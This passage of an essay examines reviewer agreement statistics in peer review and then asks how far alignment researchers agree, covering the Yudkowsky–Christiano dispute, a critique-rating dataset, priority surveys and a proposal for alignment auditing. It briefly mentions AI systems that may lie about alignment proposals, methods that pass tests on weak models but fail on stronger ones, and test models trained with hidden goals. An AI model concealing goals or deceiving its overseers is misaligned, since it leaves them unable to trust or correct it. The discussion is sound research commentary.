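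Some researchers prefer a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, when one verdict is much more common than the other. The formula is the same, except that chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of papers that the reviewers call sound. If both reviewers call 90% of the papers sound, chance agreement is only 18%. The reasoning is that most of the papers probably are sound, so few of the agreements are lucky guesses.

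| | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the paper sound? | 84% | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Is the paper important? | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A standard for rigor is supposed to keep unsound papers out, and the low kappa is a fair warning that this one may not. The two reviewers gave 20 verdicts of "unsound" between them, and the other reviewer agreed with only four of those verdicts. AC1 is still high, but two reviewers who each approved 90% of papers at random would have an AC1 of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.

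But a low kappa doesn't always mean that reviewers are bad at recognizing unsound papers. Suppose two reviewers each give the right verdict 90% of the time, independently of each other. If half of the papers are sound, the reviewers agree on 82% and kappa is 0.64. If 95% are sound, they are just as accurate and still agree on 82%, but chance agreement rises from 50% to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25.

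When reviewers give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often report single-rater reliability. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than from differences between reviewers of the same paper. It roughly equals the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores.

Reliability also depends on how much ratings differ between papers. Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers of the same paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, disagreed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023, with the variance of their ratings falling from 2.27 to 2.05. But the variance between papers fell by a larger proportion, from 0.73 to 0.49. A simple measure of reliability, the variance between papers divided by the total variance, therefore fell from 0.24 to 0.19. The submissions may have become more alike, or reviewers may have become reluctant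 to give top scores.

### Ratings of papers and proposals

Reviewers don't agree much in general. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Single-rater reliability averaged 0.34, and kappa averaged 0.17 in the studies that reported it. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, so the true figures may be lower.

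The philosopher of science Carole Lee collected results for separate criteria. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, gives single-rater reliabilities from a grant agency and two psychology journals:

| | Rigor | Importance or originality |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council | methodology, 0.15 | originality, 0.17 |
| Educational psychology journal | research design, 0.23 | significance, 0.12 |
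| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | design and analysis, 0.19 | importance of contribution, 0.28 |

Reviewers agreed more about rigor at one journal and more about importance at the other, and the grant reviewers agreed about equally on both. The grant comparison is the least direct of the three because it uses originality, which is only part of importance. The reliabilities for rigor are so low that a reviewer's score depends more on the reviewer than on the paper.

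A much larger comparison comes from computational linguistics. In 2023 the field's main conference, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), replaced its single overall score with separate scores for soundness and excitement. ACL (2023) analyzed 3,847 submissions with three reviews each and counted every score as positive or negative. All three reviewers agreed on soundness for 54% of the papers and on excitement for 44%.

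Chance explains that gap. Roughly 70% of the soundness scores were positive, while the excitement scores were closer to evenly split, so reviewers would agree more often on soundness by chance alone. ACL also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does and works for more than two reviewers. It was 0.22 for soundness and 0.23 for excitement.

The organizers were more encouraged by the accepted papers, where all three reviewers agreed about soundness 77% of the time and about excitement only 37%. They took this as a sign that it helps to ask reviewers more specific questions. But the conference had used the scores to decide which papers to accept, so nearly all of them had positive soundness scores. Alpha for these papers was only 0.03 for soundness and 0.09 for excitement. Among the rejected papers, reviewers agreed more often about excitement (50%) than about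 soundness (37%).

Another way around the problem is to compare rankings. In 2016 NeurIPS (then called NIPS) had reviewers score each paper's quality, novelty, impact and clarity. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) looks at pairs of reviewers who had read the same two papers and counts how often they ranked the two in opposite orders, leaving out ties. This test doesn't depend on whether the reviewers approved of most papers or few.

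*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reviewers disagreed about 25% to 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random scores. Each criterion had only 513 to 572 comparisons, so a five-point gap between two criteria could be due to chance.

The 2014 NeurIPS experiment is still the best evidence for the expected pattern of more agreement on rigor than on importance. Its two committees' scores matched better for quality than for impact, though quality there included originality and significance. Lee's mixed figures and the near ties at ACL and at NeurIPS in 2016 are evidence against the pattern. If reviewers do agree more about the rigor of whole papers, the difference is too small or too variable to show up consistently.

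One possible reason is that reviewers don't judge the criteria separately. At ACL, the correlation between soundness and excitement scores was 0.68. Some of that correlation is reasonable, since few people find unsound work exciting. But reviewers may also forgive gaps in a paper they like and look harder for them in one they find dull. Disagreement about excitement would then lead to disagreement in the soundness scores, even if reviewers could agree about soundness when they considered it alone.

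Reviewers in fields with well-established theories don't seem to agree more about individual submissions than reviewers in fields with little consensus. Lee's figures for single-rater reliability in the Australian data are 0.19 for the physical sciences and 0.21 for the social sciences and humanities. For the US National Science Foundation, they are 0.25 for chemical dynamics, 0.32 for solid-state physics and 0.37 for economics. Bornmann and colleagues also found that a study's discipline didn't significantly predict its reliability. This doesn't show that humanists recognize sound work as well as physicists do, because if nearly all physics proposals are competent, physicists will have a low reliability however well they judge.

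### Judgments of single criticisms

Reviewers might agree more if they judged one specific point at a time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 critical comments from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers wrote some of the comments, and three AI models wrote the rest.

The scientists first decided whether each comment was correct, meaning that it was clear and described a problem that existed in the paper. They were to mark a comment incorrect if they had even a slight doubt. They rated only the correct comments for significance, choosing significant, marginally significant or not significant. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same comments independently.

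| | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments: correctness | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Human comments: significance | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| AI comments: correctness | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| AI comments: significance | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The figures for the human comments closely resemble the worked example. The two scientists agreed much more often on correctness than on significance, but kappa is higher for significance. Both called 470 of the 568 comments correct. The published percentages imply that both called about 11 incorrect and that they disagreed on about 87. When one scientist called a comment incorrect, the other agreed only about 20% of the time.

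Their verdicts on significance were spread over three options, so they would have agreed about 40% of the time by chance, compared with 83% for correctness. Their actual agreement beat chance by 20 percentage points on significance and by only two on correctness. Having three options instead of two also lowered raw agreement on significance, because there were more ways to differ.

Kim and colleagues rely mainly on AC1 and conclude that judgments of correctness are largely stable, while significance is the most subjective criterion. Judgments of correctness are stable in the sense that a second scientist would usually repeat the first one's verdict, but for human comments this is mostly true when the verdict is "correct". An editor who wanted to discard mistaken criticisms couldn't have relied on one scientist to identify them.

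The scientists agreed much better on which of the AI comments were incorrect. They both called about 25 of 340 comments incorrect and split on about 42, so when one scientist called a comment incorrect, the other agreed about 54% of the time. For these comments, kappa was higher for correctness than for significance, as one would expect if rigor is easier to agree on. The models may have made more obvious mistakes. Their comments also had a fixed format, with a claim followed by quotations from the paper or its code and an explanation of each, which probably made them easier to check. If the format improved agreement, authors and reviewers could adopt it too.

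These results are about how scientists judge individual comments, not whole papers. A scientist judging a comment only has to check a problem that someone else has already described, but a reviewer judging a paper's rigor has to find the problems first, and reviewers find different ones. In the same study, a second human reviewer made only about 26% of the first reviewer's criticisms, although about 44% of the first reviewer's criticisms concerned a part of the paper that the second also criticized. Lee describes a similar result from more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, where two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely made the same critical point.

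Two reviewers could give a paper very different scores for rigor because they noticed different flaws. One may have found a missing control group and the other an error in the statistics, and each might accept the other's point on reading it. Showing reviewers each other's criticisms could then bring their scores closer, because each would learn of a flaw they had missed.

Ordinary discussion among reviewers is a weak test of this idea. At NeurIPS in 2016, reviewers did not discuss 842 papers, about a third of the total, and fewer than 10% of scores changed after the authors replied. In the conference's 2021 experiment with two committees, the correlation between the committees' average scores rose from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 afterward, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. If discussion had led both committees to notice the same problems, the correlation should have risen more.

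### How many reviewers it takes

Psychologists who study tests have suggested that reviewers should reach a reliability of about 0.8, or even 0.9. Averaging the scores of *n* reviewers raises reliability from *r* to *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), the Spearman–Brown formula used earlier for groups of philosophers.

At *r* = 0.2, which is typical of Lee's figures, three reviewers have a reliability of 0.43 (0.6 / 1.4). A reliability of 0.8 requires 16 reviewers (3.2 / 4), and 0.9 requires 36. At *r* = 0.12, the lowest figure in Lee's collection, found for significance in educational psychology, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 29 reviewers.

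The Australian grant reviews offer a rough check on the formula. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of about 0.2, and each proposal had a little over four reviewers on average. The formula predicts a reliability of about 0.5 for their combined score, and the researchers measured about 0.47. Lee points out that this is still below the reliability of one person marking an essay, about 0.6.

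Arbuzov and colleagues put the correlation between two reviews at 0.19 for ICLR's 2027 conference. At that level, each paper would need about 17 reviews for its average score to reach a reliability of 0.8. With 40,458 papers and three hours per review, that would take more than 1,000 working years, compared with the 188 that reviewers had spent by early November.

A smaller increase in reviews per paper, from about 3.1 to 3.9, would improve selection only slightly. In their simulation, 58.5% of the accepted papers belonged among the best 32%. The extra reviews would raise that share to 60.8% and take some 50 more working years.

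Adding reviewers reduces only the errors that differ from one reviewer to the next. If reviewers share a bias, averaging their scores makes the result more consistent but leaves the bias in place. Goldberg and colleagues found such a bias among people evaluating reviews from NeurIPS 2022. They padded ten reviews with filler, such as repeated summaries, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. Then they randomly assigned 458 people to rate either an original or a padded review. On a seven-point scale, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29.

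The padded reviews also scored higher on how well they supported their claims, although the filler added no support. That criterion is close to rigor, so sixteen such evaluators might agree very reliably that a padded argument was more rigorous.

AI reviewers make it easy to add more opinions, but their opinions overlap. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of comments from different reviewers of the same paper. The two comments made the same criticism 21% of the time when they came from different AI models, and about 3% of the time when they came from different humans. Ten AI reviewers would therefore add much less than ten people, even if each were as good as a human reviewer.

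The models can also agree without checking the work. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had several models score 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. On average, the models' overall scores correlated at 0.34 with one another and 0.22 with the experts' scores. The models agreed with one another most when they saw only the title and summary, which don't contain enough information to assess a proposal's methods. Sandström and Thelwall used medium-sized models that a funder could run on its own machines, so stronger models may behave differently.

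### A failed test or reasonable disagreement

Low reliability would disqualify most psychological tests. Single-rater reliability is above 0.9 for intelligence tests and above 0.7 for personality tests. It is about 0.2 for the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots, and close to that for expert reviewers. Psychologists normally conclude that a test this unreliable doesn't measure what it is supposed to, and some have said the same of peer review.

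Lee objects that this conclusion treats a paper's quality as a single quantity that every reviewer tries to measure. Editors often choose reviewers for their different expertise. Suppose a paper has an excellent theory and poor statistics. A theorist may give it a high score and a statistician a low one, and both may be right about the part they understand best. Choosing two theorists would have raised reliability but led to a worse decision.

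Reviewers with the same expertise can also apply a criterion differently, as Kuhn said of scientists choosing between theories. Two psychologists may both value novelty, but one looks for a new effect and the other for a new explanation. Lee cites an analysis of reviewers who recommended rejecting work that later became a citation classic or won a Nobel Prize. They complained that it was not novel or significant in the respects they considered relevant. Sandström and Thelwall, summarizing research on grants, say that reviewers often differ systematically because they emphasize different aspects of a proposal.

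Lee doesn't claim that most disagreement between reviewers is reasonable. During a scientific revolution, reviewers from rival camps may have good grounds to judge the same paper differently, but it is unclear whether they do in calmer periods. Lee wants philosophers to read actual reviews and estimate how much of the disagreement is reasonable, and says that until someone does, we can't tell whether low reliability reflects reasonable disagreement.

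The charitable interpretation is more convincing for importance than for rigor. Two reviewers with different goals can rank the same papers differently by importance without either being wrong, but if they disagree about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, one of them is wrong. Low reliability for rigor may still be partly reasonable when reviewers have checked different things. Scores alone don't show what each reviewer checked, but reviewers' comments overlap little, which suggests that they often check different things.

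Disagreement among reviewers, whether reasonable or not, makes decisions depend on who reviews the work. Lee describes a study in which a second set of reviewers at the National Science Foundation would have reversed about a quarter of the funding decisions. Fields can make up for this in different ways. Physics and astronomy have few leading journals, but those journals accept 75% to 90% of submissions, so they seldom turn away important work. Philosophy and psychology have many good journals, which can reject much more because an author who is unlucky at one can try another. This only works if the author has time to resubmit and the field has another suitable journal.

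In *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat to the Effectiveness*, Wray (2025) argues that critics have put too much emphasis on agreement between referees, and that peer review is effective at finding mistakes.

The two claims are compatible because only one referee has to notice a mistake for it to be caught. Suppose each of three referees independently has a 40% chance of spotting a serious error in a paper. At least one of them will spot it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), but any two will agree about whether the paper contains the error only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% rate at which two coin tosses match.

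This defense requires an editor who can tell a real mistake from a mistaken objection. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the scientists called 92% of the comments by each paper's best human reviewer correct, but only 79% of those by its worst. Editors who accepted every objection would reject some sound papers. Lee also notes research in which reviewers missed basic statistical mistakes. Agreement statistics don't measure how many mistakes reviewers find. Researchers can measure that more directly by planting known errors in a manuscript and counting how many of them reviewers report.

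Reviewers ought to agree most about correctness in mathematics. Some philosophers think mathematical knowledge differs from other knowledge in a way that agreement among referees might reveal. Löwe (2023) argues in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* that kappa can't detect such a difference from peer review data.

One reason may be the way kappa is calculated. Suppose 99% of submitted proofs are correct and each referee independently gives the right verdict 99% of the time. Two referees would agree on 98% of the papers, but they would agree on 96% by chance, so kappa is only 0.49. In practice, kappa would be even harder to interpret, because mathematics referees also judge whether a theorem is interesting enough to publish.

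### Systems that separate the criteria

The journal PLOS ONE asks reviewers whether research is technically sound and leaves its importance for readers to judge. eLife and the NIH ask reviewers to assess rigor and importance separately, though NIH reviewers also give a single overall score.

Combining the scores brings back much of the disagreement that scoring each criterion separately was meant to isolate, because reviewers can weigh the criteria differently. Goldberg and colleagues estimated this effect from 33,371 reviews at NeurIPS 2022 by finding the single rule that best predicted a reviewer's overall score from the scores for each criterion. The actual scores differed from the rule's predictions by an average of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale.

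That is a small difference, but many papers are close to the cutoff. ICLR's reviewers also score soundness, presentation and contribution separately before giving an overall rating. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models the 2026 conference as if it had accepted the papers with the highest average overall ratings. In that model, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's overall rating by one level would have flipped the decision for about 30% of the submissions.

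ACL tried to use its separate scores for soundness and excitement to make separate decisions. It planned to publish any sound paper, at least in a secondary collection called Findings, and to reserve the limited space at the main conference for the most exciting ones. On the review form, ACL told reviewers to ignore novelty and excitement when they scored soundness.

The organizers also hoped to make the exchange between authors and reviewers more useful. ACL's guidance on acceptance recommendations says that authors can argue productively about soundness but are unlikely to persuade a reviewer that the reviewer's research tastes are wrong. A paper with a low soundness score and a high excitement score needs revision. If a paper scores high on soundness but low on excitement, its authors may just have been unlucky to get a reviewer who didn't share their interests.

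The new scores did not make reviewers more consistent. On the full scales, alpha was about 0.32 for soundness and 0.31 for excitement. It was also about 0.32 at EMNLP 2022, a conference in the same field a year earlier, where reviewers gave a single overall score.

With separate scores for soundness and excitement, the organizers could treat disagreement about each differently. Among papers accepted to the main conference, 88% had positive soundness scores from all three reviewers, but 39% had at least one negative score for excitement. In Findings, 37% of the papers had only one reviewer who was excited about them. In effect, one negative soundness score counted heavily against a paper, but one reviewer's excitement could be enough.

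More than 80% of the authors, reviewers and chairs who answered a survey supported the change or didn't object to it, but 38% of authors and 35% of reviewers said it was a good idea that ACL could have carried out better. Some were unsure what the scores meant, and the two scales had different numbers of points. EMNLP kept the system for its 2023 conference.

A near-veto on soundness blocks some sound papers when reviewers are unreliable. Suppose each of three reviewers independently approves a sound paper 90% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time. If a conference requires all three to approve, it accepts 73% of the sound papers and 12.5% of the unsound ones. If it requires only two approvals, it accepts 97% of the sound papers and half of the unsound ones. The better rule depends on how much harm an unsound paper would do and on whether researchers whose sound paper is rejected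 can answer the objection and resubmit.

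## How far alignment researchers agree about alignment work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the best-known alignment researchers, have long disagreed about how hard alignment is. Christiano, a coauthor of the 2018 debate proposal, hopes that people can use AI systems to help supervise more capable ones. Yudkowsky thinks such plans will probably fail. In 2023 he complained that people in effective altruism, a movement that has funded much alignment research, had argued for ten years about whether he or Christiano was right and still couldn't tell. He considered both Christiano and himself honest, and inferred that if people can't decide between two honest humans, they have little hope of judging an alignment proposal from an AI that may be lying.

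One reply is that people could decide more easily if each man wrote out a concrete method, perhaps as code. Yudkowsky doubts this because, while people can find security flaws in an operating system by reading its code, they can't tell from an alignment method's code how a system will behave once it is much more capable. He expects a bad method to pass every test on a system too weak to do serious harm, and then to fail on a stronger one.

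The observers didn't agree on a conclusion, just as philosophers don't agree on Newcomb's problem. But this is only one example, and it comes from one of the two parties. Yudkowsky didn't say how many observers were undecided and how many confidently disagreed with each other.

The example is much weaker evidence about rigor, because Yudkowsky described a dispute over whom to believe, not over whose arguments were well made. Suppose a paper reports that an alignment method passed every test on current models. Followers of both men could agree that the researchers ran the tests properly, and that the method will work on stronger models if those behave like current ones. They would still disagree about whether stronger models will behave that way. Yudkowsky himself thinks researchers can tell whether some alignment work is good, and he singles out interpretability, the study of what happens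 inside a model, as an area where they can.

Finding out whether alignment researchers agree about rigor would require asking them to rate the same arguments and comparing their ratings. One group has done something close to this.

### Rating 951 critiques

Cooper and colleagues collected 442 short texts that each defend a position, and 951 critiques of those texts. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters didn't see who or what had written a critique, though they could often guess. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, four of which matter most here.

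Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z, which follows from either of them, is therefore 75% likely. If a critic refutes X, the probability of Z falls from 75% to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3.

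Strength is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. Centrality times strength is roughly the fraction by which the critique should reduce a reader's confidence in the position. Appeals to authority don't count, so a critique of dualism whose only argument is that most philosophers reject it gets a strength of 0.

Correctness is the share of a critique's statements that are true. A critique can be entirely correct but do no damage because it concerns a side issue. It can also be strong despite some false statements, if its main argument doesn't depend on them.

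Clarity is how precisely a reader can work out what the critique means after some effort. A dense but rigorous proof would normally get full marks.

The other three scales cover irrelevant padding, whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and overall quality.

None of these scales matches rigor or importance exactly. Strength comes closest to rigor, and clarity covers part of it, but strength also depends on whether the critic's premises seem true. If a position rests entirely on one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and a critic rejects one-boxing, raters have to take a side on one-boxing to rate the critique's strength. Centrality comes closest to importance, but it measures importance to the position under attack, not to the world. Even though nobody needs the toy-world paper from the earlier example, a critique that completely refuted it would have a centrality of 1.

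One of the published examples concerns approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The position is that this lets them vote honestly without having to think about strategy. According to the critique, a voter who likes A slightly more than B and hates C still has to think strategically, because if C has no chance, she should vote only for A. Four people rated it:

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Correctness | Clarity | Overall |
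|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Finnveden scored the critique much higher than Nguyen did for strength but lower for centrality, so their products of strength and centrality nearly match. He may have thought the critique proved a smaller point more completely. This is why Cooper and colleagues compare only the products.

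### How closely the raters agreed

Six people rated the critiques, and four of them co-wrote the paper. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The other five raters contributed 512 ratings, with Caspar Oesterheld contributing the most at 211. The totals imply that at least 614 critiques, or 65%, had only one rater.

Cooper and colleagues report disagreement as one combined figure, not separately for each scale. The figure is normally a weighted average of the gaps between two raters' scores. The gap in overall quality counts for half, the gap in centrality × strength for a fifth, and the gaps in correctness and clarity for a tenth each. The gaps in padding and single-issue focus make up the rest. Cooper and Oesterheld differed by an average of 0.139 on the 209 critiques they both rated. Two other raters differed from Cooper by 0.151 and 0.159 on the critiques they shared. On the same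 three sets of critiques, OpenAI's GPT-5 differed from Cooper by between 0.20 and 0.21.

These figures aren't corrected for chance agreement. The average critique scored only a little over 0.3 for overall quality, so two people who gave nearly everything a low score would appear to agree fairly well.

To study agreement more closely, four people rated the same 52 critiques independently, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their scores. They were told to change a score only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed. The raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterward. In nearly every case where people had started far apart, their final scores were all within 0.3 of each other.

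Some of the initial disagreement was probably due to carelessness. Cooper rechecked most of the 52 ratings before seeing anyone else's scores, and their average distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. This rechecking achieved most of the improvement one could expect from the discussion. Large disagreements about correctness often arose because someone had misjudged the share of true statements by eye.

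Other disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different views about how much detail a critic needs to provide. Raters also disagreed about what they could assume as background. For example, one text argues that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn, and a critic replies with a principle that many people find plausible but philosophers have attacked. A rater could judge the critique by how plausible the principle looks or take those attacks into account. An author could prevent some of these disputes by stating the background more fully, which is also part of being rigorous.

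In one case, the raters largely agreed about how strong a critique was, although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. This is a single observation of a pattern that Chalmers and Carlsmith believe is common in philosophy.

Two of the disagreements that survived the discussion followed a different pattern. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critic compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. All four raters whose scores appear in the paper gave the critique a centrality of 1, but they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, and their scores for strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83.

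The other position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Again, all four raters gave this objection a centrality of 1, but their strength ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. They disagreed about whether anyone defending the position would already have taken this right into account.

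In both cases the raters agreed on what mattered to the argument but disagreed about how well the critic had argued. If centrality stands for importance and strength for rigor, this pattern is the reverse of the usual claim about philosophy. Cooper and colleagues chose these examples because the raters disagreed about them, so the examples can't show how common the pattern is.

### One reference rater

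In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues announced an enlarged dataset of 560 positions and 1,461 critiques in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. According to Epoch AI, an organization that tracks progress in AI, a model's main score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the human experts' overall ratings. The dataset's makers estimate that even an ideal rater would reach only about 0.85, because human ratings contain errors.

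That would imply a reliability of about 0.72 (0.85²) for the human ratings, far above the 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal reviews. But these raters used a detailed rubric and rated much shorter texts. The critiques also ranged from excellent to hopeless, which makes high reliability easier to reach.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid risky gambles and used part of the dataset to check whether the training had affected the models' judgment of arguments. Their paper, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, attributes the scores to "a reference human rater". This differs from Epoch AI's description but is compatible with it, because the average of one rating is that rating. Even in the enlarged dataset, Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, and the totals imply that more than half have no second rating.

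A model with a high score is therefore mainly good at predicting what Cooper thinks of an argument. Predicting Cooper's opinion could still be a useful standard if Cooper is a good judge. But we can't say that the model agrees with expert consensus, because for most critiques nobody has checked whether there is one.

The critiques with several ratings are better evidence, but they show agreement within a small group of people, most of whom worked on the same project. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. They also don't report agreement on AI safety separately from agreement on topics such as ethics or voting. A more demanding test would have followers of Yudkowsky and of Christiano rate the same critiques of both men's arguments.

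Models are getting better at matching the human ratings. In a 2025 test, Cooper and colleagues compared models' rankings of critiques of the same position with Cooper's, counting a mistake more heavily when Cooper had rated the two critiques further apart. The average error was 0.080 for GPT-5 and 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, gave the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.9 for overall quality, while the three human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. Like them, the model rated the critique as clear and central, but it failed to identify the critique as wrong.

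As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, on a broader index that combines these ratings with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Cooper and colleagues estimated the ceiling at about 91 and expected models to approach the limit for rating arguments within about a year.

### Which research looks promising

Surveys of research priorities are about importance. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Respondents scored an area's importance from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They scored its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. An area's "promise"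 is the product of its two average scores.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
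| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The raters of these areas agreed closely, but there were very few of them. An average importance of 4.67 from three people means that two gave a 5 and one gave a 4. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and the 53 who took part made 546 assessments, or about five per area. If an additional rater had given the top area a 3 for importance, its average would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise to about 19.1, tying it for fourth place.

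The raters also chose which areas to judge. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in the areas and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew well. If a deception researcher and a hacking researcher each rate only their own area and give it a 5, the two areas look equally important, even if each researcher would have put the other's area last. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, as one would expect if researchers think well of their own work.

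Some of the differences in promise come from the budget and deadline specified in the survey question. Eight areas, including work on getting models to reveal what they know, scored high on importance but low on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programs lasting several years. A funder with more money and time could accept every rating in the survey and still choose different projects.

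Other organizers have put the same statements to everyone on a panel, which makes comparison easier. For CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 14 researchers privately rated their agreement with 14 statements on an 11-point scale. They weren't a representative sample, because most of them focused on risks of extreme suffering, an unusual specialty. According to *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, which introduced a similar panel of 15, many people have very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands.

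Agreement on a panel can also come from the way the organizers put it together. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and then given them memos by prominent members of the same circle. If the complaint is accurate, the organizers helped create the agreement they measured. The commenter guessed that the participants represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

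### Deference to a few leaders

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that alignment researchers rely too much on a small group of leaders. People who design model architectures can check whether a new design predicts text better for the same amount of computing power. Alignment researchers have no measure that they trust as much. Often the only feedback on a project is how well people receive the finished paper, so researchers work on whatever a few leaders think is important. Progress then depends on how much time those leaders have to give advice. The leaders may also be wrong, and Marks points out that they don't all agree.

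If he is right, surveys of alignment researchers overcount independent opinions. When 50 researchers take their priorities from five leaders, their answers provide about as much evidence as the leaders' answers alone. The argument Yudkowsky described follows the same pattern, since people were asking which man to believe.

Marks wants to measure progress in alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals and harmful behavior in a model. Researchers would train models with known faults, then test whether an AI agent finds the faults more often when given a new tool, such as one for interpreting a model's internal activity. People who disagree about whether interpretability is promising could look at the result.

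The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads people. He argues that major scientific advances introduce new ways of describing the world, and that nobody can specify beforehand which problems they will solve. Telling Einstein to pick a number and improve it would have held him back. Ngo also thinks young researchers should be unsure what to work on, since the field is confusing. He considers learning to judge research for themselves central to becoming good scientists, and says science succeeds because scientists answer to evidence rather than to their peers.

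Marks agreed that a bad measure is worse than none but said he was defending one particular measure. He added that solving a problem nobody else can is a good way to show that an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945 by producing a larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

Ngo's objection is stronger against measures in general than against this one, because he didn't explain what was wrong with counting how many planted faults an agent finds. Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the proposal seemed reasonable, was more specifically concerned that the test models might differ too much from the dangerous systems that researchers worry about. Marks had a similar worry, and he admitted that good test models take a lot of work to build. The best one available had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work. Researchers could therefore agree that a tool had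 raised the success rate and still disagree about whether it would help with the systems that matter, a gap that also divides followers of Yudkowsky and Christiano.

Their exchange took place on the AI Alignment Forum, which shares its voting system with a larger discussion site, LessWrong. Readers can vote twice on a comment, once for its overall value and once for whether they agree with it. A reader can therefore upvote a well-argued comment and still vote against its conclusion. Readers may also value a comment for raising an important subject, so the first vote doesn't measure only rigor.

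Ngo's opening objection scored 24 for value and 6 for agreement, Marks's first reply scored 21 and 5, and Ngo's second comment scored 16 and 12. Readers thus gave positive scores on both votes to comments that contradicted each other. It's unclear from the totals whether the same people supported both sides or each side had its own supporters. Across the eight comments in the discussion, the two scores had a correlation of about 0.4, but one short discussion is too little evidence of how closely they usually match.

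### Compared with philosophy

Philosophers have had far longer than alignment researchers to develop shared standards. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of the work people want and few experts who can judge it. It also has far fewer possible judges than philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to their second survey, while O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers from a field that includes cybersecurity as well as alignment. AE Studio's earlier *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* drew on about 125 alignment researchers.

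Most professional philosophers have doctorates in philosophy, so they have learned similar habits of argument. Alignment researchers come from machine learning, mathematics, philosophy and elsewhere, and they may expect different things from a good paper. One referee may ask for an experiment where another would ask the author to state a missing premise.

Members of a small field can agree easily if they read the same posts and know one another. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, just as philosophers' opinions of departments are weak evidence when they learned the departments' reputations from the same colleagues.

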